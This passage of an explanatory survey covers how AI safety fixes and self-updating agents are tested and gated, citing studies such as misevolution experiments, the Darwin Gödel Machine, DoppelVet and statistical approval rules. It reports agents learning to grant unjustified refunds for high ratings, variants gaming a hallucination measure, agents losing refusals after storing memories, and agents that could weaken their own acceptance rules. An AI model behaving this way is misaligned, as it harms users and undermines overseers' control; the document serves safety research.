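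| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

The new repair gave the largest safety gain, but RESTA had the same average across the four columns and didn't increase unnecessary refusals. SafetyLock made the models much less useful. The general ability scores are too low to be much evidence about side effects. In derivatives of a much larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, the new repair raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 points and general ability by 2.5.

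Although the average results were good, the new repair lowered the overall scores of three of the eight Llama models by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Han and Takahashi improved one of these results by using different harmless prompts to find the direction, but they had to test the repaired model to discover the problem. They also found that relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. They didn't test the repair against attackers who adapt their prompts to it, and they warn that reversing the repair could weaken refusals.

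Other researchers have tried to make safety corrections reusable. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) exchanged safety directions between the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 and improved the safety scores of both. The exchange was possible because the two models have the same internal width. *EnchTable* (2025) obtains its correction by fine-tuning a substitute model on harmful data, so the developer has to create an unsafe model and keep it secure. *SafeGene* (2026) distils safe behaviour from an aligned model into a small add-on for other models, but distillation might also transfer other traits of the aligned model.

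A safety correction is also an update, so it needs testing on each model that receives it. In the two-weight example, a correction of (−0.3, 0) would repair the unsafe model at (0.9, 1.5) by lowering its product to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The same correction would only lower the product of a model at (0.9, 1.8) to 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, so the developer would need a larger correction.

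## Agents that approve their own updates

Agents that carry stored lessons from one task to the next can change their behaviour without a training run, so a busy agent could store more lessons in a day than a person could review. In many experimental systems, software inside the agent's own loop decides which lessons to keep.

An agent may store a lesson as a memory, such as a note about a customer's preference, or as a skill, which is a written procedure or piece of code for a certain kind of task. Some agents also revise their standing prompt, their own program code or their workflow (the order in which they plan, act and check).

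### From experience to stored lesson

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) divides the loop into steps. The agent works on a task and receives feedback, perhaps from a test or a user. A proposer, often the agent's own language model, turns the record of the task and the feedback into one or more candidate updates. A selection rule scores the candidates and picks one or none. The system then stores the chosen update, and the changed agent starts the next task.

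*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that keeps submitting code it hasn't tested. The agent identifies the habit from its records and proposes a change to its own prompt. It tries the new prompt on programming tasks that it didn't use to write the change, and keeps the prompt if it passes.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) calls the simplest rule a "greedy gate", which accepts any candidate that outscores the current version. According to the paper, a worse update can look better by chance or because the same test tasks are used repeatedly.

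*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes three kinds of system. In the first, a person reviews every update. In the second, the system updates itself and software approves each update, but people still control deployment. In the third, software also approves each update, and the system runs with no human intervention.

### Usefulness and permission

Chen and colleagues distinguish evidence that an update is useful from permission to reuse it. In their model, each candidate update has a usefulness score and a separate condition covering safety and authorisation, which a high score doesn't satisfy.

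Suppose a traveller in a hurry tells an assistant to book a train without asking her to confirm. The booking goes well, and the assistant stores the lesson "book without asking for confirmation" because it saves time. But she gave permission for only one train, and the assistant could now apply the lesson to next month's flights or, if the company shares memories between users, to other people's bookings. A filter for harmful content would not flag it. As Chen and colleagues point out, information that was legitimate where it arose can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely.

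*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats which users, projects or code branches may receive an update as a separate decision. It also describes how GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, verifies a stored fact about a project before relying on it and discards entries that go unused. The check protects against relying on facts that have become outdated since the agent stored them.

A permission check can only apply the rules someone has given it. If nobody has told the system that payments need confirmation, the train lesson will pass the check.

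### Measured losses of safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that causes unintended harm. They tested existing self-updating systems before and after self-improvement. In two experiments, they asked the agents to write harmful code.

| What the agent updated | Refused, before | Refused, after | Attack succeeded, before | Attack succeeded, after |
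|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory agent, which used the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of real software faults three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, although its weights had not changed. The researchers compared it with an agent that had no summaries, so any long text about programming in the prompt might have caused part of the drop in refusals.

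In the workflow experiment, software searched over 20 rounds for the workflow that scored best on short programming problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts and selected the best. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which were also more dangerous when the request was for malicious software.

A single lesson can be enough to cause a failure. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. In a larger test, they wrote the histories themselves and gave them to seven models. The models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without the memories.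 Because the researchers had built tempting shortcuts into these histories, the figure measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not how often agents acquire them in ordinary use.

Tools that an agent writes and saves pose a different risk. The researchers gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive and then receive an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time. In a little over half of these cases, the saved tool was insecure. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so reviewing the tool when the agent saved it would not have revealed the problem.

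Simple fixes helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the memory agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Telling the workflow's selection step to consider safety raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for today's agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

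The system starts with one simple programming agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the records of its test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The underlying language model never changes.

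After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

These improvements also transferred to other models. The researchers had developed the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 59.5% and the original 19.0%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. A company could therefore improve an agent's code with one model and use it with the next, though the gain would vary. These tests measured only programming.

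The archive also accepted agents that scored lower than their parents. The best agent's ancestors included two of these, so requiring a higher score at every step would have ended that line. A developer can reasonably keep weak versions in an isolated environment as starting points and apply stricter checks to any version that leaves it. But if no one tests the versions inside for safety, a fault may pass to many descendants before anyone looks for it.

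In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues also had the system try to reduce hallucination, where a model states false things. Some variants gamed the measure, scoring better without fixing the problem. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, this kind of loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, recorded each one's full ancestry, and monitored the code changes. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents and didn't deploy any of them.

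The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. Some later systems, including Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by looking at whole family lines of agents. An agent that can edit its own acceptance rule could weaken it. This is one reason *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the power to approve updates from the ability to propose them.

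### Testing an agent after every lesson

A test at the end of a long run of updates can miss a skill that the agent gained early and then lost. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark for tracking a single skill from one update to the next. The agents trade in a simulated market based partly on real prices. They can change their stored memories or skills, but not their weights.

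The benchmark contains 1,800 sequences of tasks, or paths, each with five learning episodes. The researchers save a copy of the agent's stored lessons before the first episode and after each of the five, then test all six checkpoints on episodes that the agent never learns from. The score is the trading return, with penalties for breaking risk limits. A "harmful" update here makes the agent trade worse, which isn't the same as making it unsafe in the ordinary sense.

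In a third of the paths, the agent learns about one kind of market for two episodes and then about unrelated kinds for three. The researchers then retest it on the first kind to see whether the later lessons made it perform worse. They compare it with an agent that stores nothing, because a language model's decisions vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

SkillOpt, one of the methods tested, edits a single document of written instructions. The agent's score fell on 20.8% of these paths with SkillOpt, compared with 23.6% for the agent that stored nothing. But SkillOpt's average loss over all the paths was 1.45 points, compared with 0.93, and its average loss in the worst tenth was 12.7 points, compared with 7.5. The worst tenth accounted for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss and about 81% of the other agent's, so some concentration is normal in this market, but SkillOpt's bad paths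 were considerably worse. A gate that checks only the average could approve an update method that usually works but occasionally does serious damage.

The order of the lessons also mattered. In a small test, the researchers gave SkillOpt the same five episodes in different orders. In the original order, it finished 5.6 points above the agent that stored nothing, and in the reverse order, it finished 3.9 points below that agent. Reviewing each lesson separately would not have revealed this, just as OpenAI's separate tests of the changes in its GPT-4o update didn't reveal their combined effect.

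### Moving skills to another model

Lin and colleagues also gave three smaller models skills written by agents using Qwen3.8-Max, a large model. SkillBoost, another method they tested, writes several versions of a skill document and tries them on practice cases before choosing one. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each smaller model on the large model's task records. The table shows the change in trading score.

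| What the model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from SkillBoost | +0.27 | +0.03 | +1.96 |
| Skills from SkillOpt | +0.19 | −0.02 | +0.46 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.14 | +0.11 | +2.19 |

A written skill can transfer about as much improvement as fine-tuning, and it's easier to inspect and remove. But the benefit depended heavily on the receiving model. The same SkillBoost document that helped the 27B model barely helped the 9B one. In some cases, a transferred skill improved the model's explanation of its decision but not the decision itself, so a reviewer who read only the explanations could have overestimated the skill's value. The experiment didn't test whether the skills affected the receiving models' safety.

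### The cost of caution

A stricter gate blocks more harmful updates but also rejects more good ones. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing two acceptance rules. The safeguarded rule required a candidate update to improve results on practice cases and limited how many of those cases could get worse. The open rule had no such requirements. The researchers then tested the candidates on new episodes to see which decisions were right.

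| Result | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved later results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between practice cases and new episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, mainly by accepting fewer updates. They didn't make the practice cases any better at predicting later results, as the last row shows.

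If both error rates refer to the same set of decisions, the safeguarded rule prevents about 6 harmful updates and misses about 16 improvements per 100 decisions. That is worthwhile if a harmful update does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a missed improvement would have done good (16.5 ÷ 6.2). The harm easily exceeds that threshold for an agent that might leak medical records in order to answer slightly faster. An agent can also propose a missed improvement again later, while a harmful update stays in use until someone notices it.

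Even in trading, the more cautious, safeguarded rule seems to have helped. Agents that used it finished 0.37 points ahead on new episodes similar to their training and 1.42 points ahead on less similar ones, and they lost less of what they had learned earlier.

Caution causes a different problem when the world changes. In one example, the market's earlier pattern had reversed. A candidate skill raised the score on the new pattern by 12.1 points but lowered it on the earlier tasks by an average of 2.9. SkillBoost's safeguards rejected the skill for doing worse on an old task, although the old pattern no longer applied. Developers who want to protect past behaviour therefore have to decide which parts of it they still want. For instance, an agent should probably keep refusing to leak passwords, but it shouldn't keep following last year's refund policy.

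### Two updates with the same score

The practice cases in EvoPathBench did not predict an agent's later scores well. An acceptance rule may also miss a difference because none of its evidence records it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a nearby conveyor belt.

The agent's acceptance rule uses two numbers, the reward for reaching the destination and the number of steps taken. The researchers found four candidate updates that each earned a reward of 50 in 5 steps. Two of them left the sushi alone and scored 50 on a separate safety measure that the rule does not use. The other two displaced the sushi and scored 0 on that measure.

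No adjustment to the rule can separate the good updates from the bad ones. Let *r*(*u*) stand for all the evidence the rule receives about an update *u*, and let *g* be the rule that turns this evidence into a decision. If two updates *u* and *v* produce the same evidence, so that *r*(*u*) = *r*(*v*), then

*g*(*r*(*u*)) = *g*(*r*(*v*))

because a function gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A rule that requires a reward of at least 45 accepts all four sushi updates, and one that requires at least 55 rejects all four. Converting the evidence into a probability first doesn't help, since identical evidence produces identical probabilities.

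The proof doesn't imply that every group of equal-scoring updates contains a harmful one. Duan and colleagues tried every update in six small worlds and found that four of the worlds had groups containing both safe and harmful updates. Where a mixed group exists, the only solution is to collect evidence the rule doesn't already have.

### How DoppelVet compares updates

DoppelVet collects this evidence by looking for an alternative to the proposed update that earns exactly the same score but behaves differently. In the small worlds, where an update is a short program, the software can list the possible programs. For a written memory, it slightly changes the conditions under which the agent should act. For example, if the instruction is to change a booking once the customer has given a reference number, the alternative might be to wait until the customer has also approved the new price.

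The software runs every alternative on the same fixed set of tasks, using isolated copies of the agent. It discards any alternative whose evidence differs at all from the candidate's, then selects from the rest the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the candidate's. In the small worlds, it measures this by comparing the contents of the board and the reward at each step, and for customer-service agents, by comparing the order in which they use their tools and the text of the conversations. The search doesn't use safety labels, so nobody has to specify in advance that sushi matters. If no alternative behaves differently, DoppelVet makes no judgment and leaves the agent as it was.

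DoppelVet then replays the candidate and the chosen alternative from the same starting state. A language model reads both records and judges whether the candidate introduces a significant risk that the alternative avoids. In the sushi example, one record would show a route that disturbs the plates, and the other would show a route that reaches the same place without touching them.

Language models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first or second. DoppelVet therefore asks the judge twice, swapping the order, and averages the two risk scores:

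*R* = ½ × (score with candidate first + score with candidate second)

Suppose the judge would give a candidate a risk score of 60 but adds 10 points to whatever it reads first and subtracts 10 from whatever it reads second. The candidate scores 70 when read first and 50 when read second, and the average is 60. If the two readings lead to opposite decisions, DoppelVet rejects neither update and stores nothing.

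A candidate with a low enough average must still pass fixed checks, such as whether it has the right format. When DoppelVet stores an update, it also records the earlier state, the evidence and the decision. Monitoring continues afterwards, and the system can restore the earlier state if something goes wrong.

The trial runs use most of the compute. Testing 20 alternatives on 10 tasks takes about 200 runs, while the final comparison takes only two requests to the judge.

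### What DoppelVet caught

Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges. Each model judged a candidate first from its full record alone and then alongside an alternative. The researchers scored the judges by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful update a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

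| Judge | Small worlds, alone | Small worlds, compared | Customer service, alone | Customer service, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Average of all nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

Claude Opus 5 hardly needed the comparison in the small worlds. The proof applies to a rule that uses only the reward and the number of steps, but this judge could read the whole record and notice the damage. A developer with a strong judge might therefore get much of the benefit by showing it more evidence. The comparison helped weaker judges most, and it helped all nine in the customer-service conversations.

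AUC measures ranking, but a gate also needs a cut-off. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge and a cut-off chosen on separate cases, DoppelVet accepted 226 of 260 safe updates (87%) and 10 of 186 harmful ones (about 5%).

The researchers also ran 464 programs through ten rounds of self-updating each. Under the original acceptance rule, 30.39% of the programs fell below their starting level of safety in at least one round. With the best of the other safety methods, 6.68% did. With DoppelVet, two programs (0.43%) did, and both had recovered by the end. DoppelVet accepted 89.58% of the safe updates it could have accepted.

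The results for customer service are weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers compared each candidate with a conversation already known to be safe, which a real system wouldn't have. When DoppelVet built its own pairs of notes with equal scores, one note led to more violations than the other in 28 pairs. DoppelVet chose the safer note in 17 of these, compared with about 14 expected from guessing. In 176 new conversations, agents using the notes DoppelVet had selected broke a rule 19.3% of the time, compared with 22.7% under the original acceptance rule.

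The work is also a preprint, and its strongest results come from worlds small enough for software to try every possible update. An agent that writes its own code has far more possible updates, so the search could miss the alternative that would have exposed a fault. The method also requires replaying tasks from the same state. This is hard if the agent has sent emails or made payments, unless the developer builds a realistic simulation.

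Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show that either update is safe. If the candidate knocks over one plate of sushi and the alternative knocks over two, the candidate looks better. If both routes knock over the same plate, the judge may not flag a problem. For this reason, DoppelVet never stores the alternative automatically, and a developer would still need an absolute limit on how much damage an update may cause.

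### Testing and repairing prompt changes

A gate could also try to repair a faulty update, which might keep its useful part. Kicker's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a procedure for this in a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but here the assistant changes only its written instructions, not its weights or program code.

The procedure compares the proposed instructions with the current ones on tasks in which an outsider tries to misuse the assistant. In one task, the owner asks for help with her inbox. An email from a clinic contains a blood-pressure reading and a change of medication, and another email claims that she must forward the visit summary to an outside company to get her money back. With the proposed instructions, the assistant drafted a message disclosing private health information in two of three runs. In all three runs with the repaired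 instructions, it summarised the emails and asked the owner before sharing anything.

When a task fails, the procedure repeats it to see whether the failure recurs. It then undoes parts of the update to find the likely cause, and either adds a rule or has a language model rewrite the faulty passage. The repaired version must pass the failed tasks and a wider set of tests, be no riskier than the current instructions, and meet a standard of usefulness. If a test for unauthorised disclosure has failed repeatedly, the update can't go ahead even after a repair. If no version passes, the assistant keeps its current instructions.

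Kicker tried two deliberately risky edits on three models, and the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for being too risky and 8 for not being useful enough. Because the attempts repeated the same two edits, this mostly shows that the procedure can reject bad updates. In Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits without the check would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attacks to 39 with one edit and 55 with the other. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits caused at most one violation, so there was little to catch. None of the 20 repairs that used ready-made clauses passed the tests.

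Repairs written by a language model did better. In GPT-5.6 Luna, one repair reduced violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 89.7% to 100%. But a human-written general rule about authority did equally well. For a known risk such as sharing private data, a developer may therefore get the same protection with less effort by writing a clear rule. The repair procedure would be more useful for failures nobody has anticipated, but Kicker gave the repairing model general rules about authorisation, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have found them unaided.

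Kicker also transferred a repair from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-14B without changing it. Under stronger attacks, violations fell from 58 out of 84 to 15 out of 84, and safe completion rose from 19.5% to 64.4%. Although the repair had passed the gate on the first model, almost 18% of the attacks still succeeded on the second. Like copied weight changes, a repair that passes on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

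DoppelVet could flag a side effect that nobody had listed, while Kicker's procedure tests for named kinds of failure and can try to fix them. A developer could use both, though each additional check increases the resources an update requires. Kicker's tests cover only 29 situations and rely partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to identify violations. Kicker states that the gate provides no statistical guarantee of safety.

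Kicker also found that a deleted memory can return. Its researchers deleted an entry about a travel itinerary and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared because the system had extracted the information again from the original conversation, which was still on file. The assistant has a more thorough way of forgetting a subject, which this test didn't use. A developer who finds a harmful lesson in an agent's memory may also need to remove or mark the experience behind it, or the agent could learn the same lesson again.

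## How much testing can rule out a hidden loss of safety

The decision at a gate usually rests on a limited number of trials. In each trial, a developer might give the candidate a harmful request and record whether it refuses. A candidate that passes every trial can still fail occasionally in use, and simple statistics show how often it might.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a fraction *p* of requests of a certain kind. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is

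(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*. With no failures, the bound is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.01% after 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%.

Even a 0.01% rate of unsafe answers can add up to many in a popular product. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users made one request of the tested kind every week, that rate would mean 90,000 unsafe answers a week.

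The calculation also assumes independent trials, but testers often ask the same question in several wordings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six wordings of each question and found that the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, 300 such trials would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and finding no failures would not rule out a failure rate of 3%. Kaplan also criticises a well-known misalignment evaluation for using only eight questions. Asking them thousands of times would measure a model's answers to those eight precisely but reveal little about its answers to others.

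### Showing that a candidate is no worse

Developers often compare a candidate with the current version and approve it if they find no significant difference. A candidate can easily pass this comparison when the test is small. Suppose the current version fails 5 of 1,000 trials and the candidate fails 8. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.36 points, so it isn't statistically significant. But the data are also compatible with a rise of 0.9 points, which would nearly triple the failure rate.

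A non-inferiority test, or no-worse-than test, puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and approves the candidate only if

measured rise in failures + 1.645 × standard error < margin

With a margin of 0.5 points, the candidate in the example fails, because 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.36 is about 0.9. If the developer ran 10,000 trials per version and got the same rates, the total would be 0.49 and the candidate would pass, even though the test would also show that it was significantly worse than the current version. The developer would have decided in advance to tolerate a loss of that size, so the margin needs as much thought as the number of trials.

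Tolerated losses can add up over successive updates, as may have happened with GPT-4o. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. One simple policy they considered compares every modification with the first approved version. This limits the total decline, but it could approve a version that has lost all the improvements made since the first. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that didn't control the error rate over the whole series of modifications.

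### The size of test needed for rare failures

Comparing two low failure rates takes far more trials than most people would expect. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed for each model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test would miss a real difference of the size tested for one time in five. To tell a failure rate of 0.2% from 0.1%, a developer needs about 23,500 trials per model, or 47,000 in total. If the rates were ten times lower, the developer would need about ten times as many trials.

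Published misalignment rates for open models are often below 1%. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and argues that most reported changes of this size in a single model are too small for the tests used to detect reliably.

Changes in behaviour that is neither very rare nor almost universal take less testing to detect. Kaplan wrote 30 questions to see whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, and used a second model to classify the answers. With a few hundred replies per model, comparisons on these questions and a similar set about accepting oversight could detect shifts of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. To check for false alarms, Kaplan sampled each model's answers twice and compared the two sets. On the resource questions, the 95% interval for the difference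 excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier. A shift on such questions is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often the model will now help with a rare and dangerous request.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

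Choosing a model because it has the highest test score tends to inflate that score. Suppose a pipeline picks the highest scorer from 20 equally good candidates. On average, chance alone will raise the winner's score about 1.9 standard deviations of test noise above its true ability. If the test has 500 questions and each candidate has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points, so the inflation is about 3.3 points. Safety scores are inflated in the same way if the developer uses them to pick the winner.

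The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that played no part in choosing it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with an image classifier in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions with different learning rates and picked the most accurate on one set of images. The first winner was 11.7 points more accurate than the version before it on the images used to choose it, and 11.9 points more accurate on a separate set. The second winner was 0.43 points more accurate on the images used to choose it, but 0.02 points less accurate on the separate set. The team kept the earlier version.

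Reusing the confirmation questions can gradually bring the problem back. If a developer rejects a candidate, looks at its mistakes and tests an improved version on the same questions, the next result will probably be too favourable.

### Small risks over many updates

A low risk per update can become a high risk overall. If each update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a regression that the gate misses, the chance of at least one in 100 updates is

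1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, 100 updates would take about three weeks.

The 1% in this example is the risk per update, which depends on both how often the training process produces harmful updates and how often the gate wrongly accepts them. If one update in ten is harmful and the gate accepts 5% of those, the risk per update is 0.5%, and the chance of at least one regression over 100 updates is about 39%. A developer who knows only the gate's error rate can't calculate that chance.

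### Gates that require statistical evidence

Philip Thomas and colleagues published an influential approach in 2019. They called their methods Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of unsafe behaviour, *g*, so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated error probability, *δ*. The algorithm must satisfy

probability that *g* ≤ 0 is at least 1 − *δ*

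*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual design and applies it to language models. The algorithm uses one part of its data to train and select a candidate, and the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on *g*. The candidate fails if the bound is above zero. For language models, *g* depends on the average harmfulness of the replies, so a rare but very harmful reply could barely change the average.

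Strict guarantees need a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that makes few assumptions, gives a bound for any score between 0 and 1:

average score + √(ln(1/*δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

With 1,000 trials and *δ* = 0.05, the extra term is 3.9 percentage points, even if every trial passed. The 3/*n* rule gives 0.3% in the same case because it relies on each trial either passing or failing. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on Seldonian algorithms, acknowledges that strict ones tend to need too much data to be practical. It recommends "quasi-Seldonian" versions, which need less data but meet the limit only approximately.

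### Sharing an error allowance among updates

A Seldonian test covers one decision. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to a long series of decisions with the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which replaces the formal proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical evidence. The developer sets a limit on the chance of ever accepting an update that is no improvement, such as 5% over the system's whole life. Each test uses up part of this allowance, whether or not the candidate passes. One rule gives test number *k* an error level of

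*α*ₖ = 0.05 ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)]

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The chance of at least one error can't exceed their sum, so it stays below 5% too.

SGM can measure evidence by betting on the candidate in each trial. The stake starts at 1. It might, for example, grow by half when only the candidate succeeds, shrink by half when only the current version succeeds, and otherwise stay the same. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. The developer can therefore check after every trial and stop once the stake reaches that level. At an error level *α* of 5%, the stake must reach 20, which takes eight wins in a row. On the tenth test of the series, it must reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row.

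The later tests therefore reject many good updates. Wu and colleagues calculated that in one simulated setting, a test limited to 512 trials would accept a small improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth level. They also prove that with a fixed limit on the strength of evidence from each test, the system will eventually stop accepting updates.

In their main experiment, the researchers had software adjust the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, and repeated this 2,000 times. When a quick screening test made the decisions, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one update that was no improvement. With SGM, none did, which by the researchers' method puts an upper limit of about 0.19% on the true rate of such runs. SGM needed 8.9 times as many comparisons as the screening test. But a simpler rule that gave every test the same 5% level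 also made no errors, and it used fewer comparisons than SGM. The experiment supports testing the winner again, but it doesn't show that the shared allowance adds anything. In the current version of the paper, the researchers no longer count some of their earlier image and game results as certified improvements.

SGM's rule is a poor fit for safety. Most useful updates leave safety unchanged, and a gate that demanded an improvement in safety would reject them all. *TRUST*, the method proposed in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, uses a no-worse-than margin. It also replaces the limit on the chance of any error with a limit on the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. The error level for each test is

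*α* = *ρ* × *B* × (number of updates accepted so far + 1)

where *B* is the remaining allowance and *ρ* is the fraction of it to spend. If *B* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the level is 1% before any acceptances and 5% after four. The test can become more lenient because one mistake among five accepted updates is a smaller share than one among one.

The researchers compared gates for agents that rewrote their own prompts, memories and workflows over 30 rounds. They used two language models and three benchmarks covering reading and programming. The PACE gate tests each update separately, and the two versions of SGM use different formulas for the bound. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

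| Gate | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Final gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| SGM (Hoeffding) | 0% | 2.8 |
| SGM (Bernstein) | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

Although the greedy gate accepted many bad updates, it reached almost the same final score as TRUST because it also accepted more good ones. That final score would not be very reassuring if it measured safety and each bad update went straight to users. SGM's low error rates are weak evidence here because one version accepted no updates and the other accepted only three across all the runs.

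The formal guarantee for TRUST was much weaker than its results. The researchers set it to allow up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose at least 10 points. The proof also requires a correction for reused test questions, but the paper gives no way to calculate the right size for it. In one setting, 23.3% of the updates accepted without the correction brought no improvement, and a strong correction reduced that to zero. All of these experiments measured task performance, so they don't show how well such a gate would protect refusals.

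### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Another approach is to prove that a whole range of updates is acceptable before anyone proposes one. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a lower and an upper limit for each of a model's weights. Together, these limits form a box around the current weights, with one dimension per weight. The certificate guarantees that for every model in the box,

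average error on the original task ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is a limit the developer has chosen. The developer can then train on any new data with any method. If training moves a weight outside its limits, software moves it back to the nearest limit.

For example, the two-weight model from the section on copying weight changes was safe as long as the product of its weights was at most 1. If the first weight stays between 0 and 0.8 and the second between 0 and 1.25, the product can't exceed 1, so every model in this box is safe. An update that moves the weights from (0.5, 1) to (0.9, 1.5) would be unsafe, and the software would change the result to (0.8, 1.25). It would also change (0.9, 1) to (0.8, 1), even though that update was safe, because no single box can contain every safe model without also containing unsafe ones.

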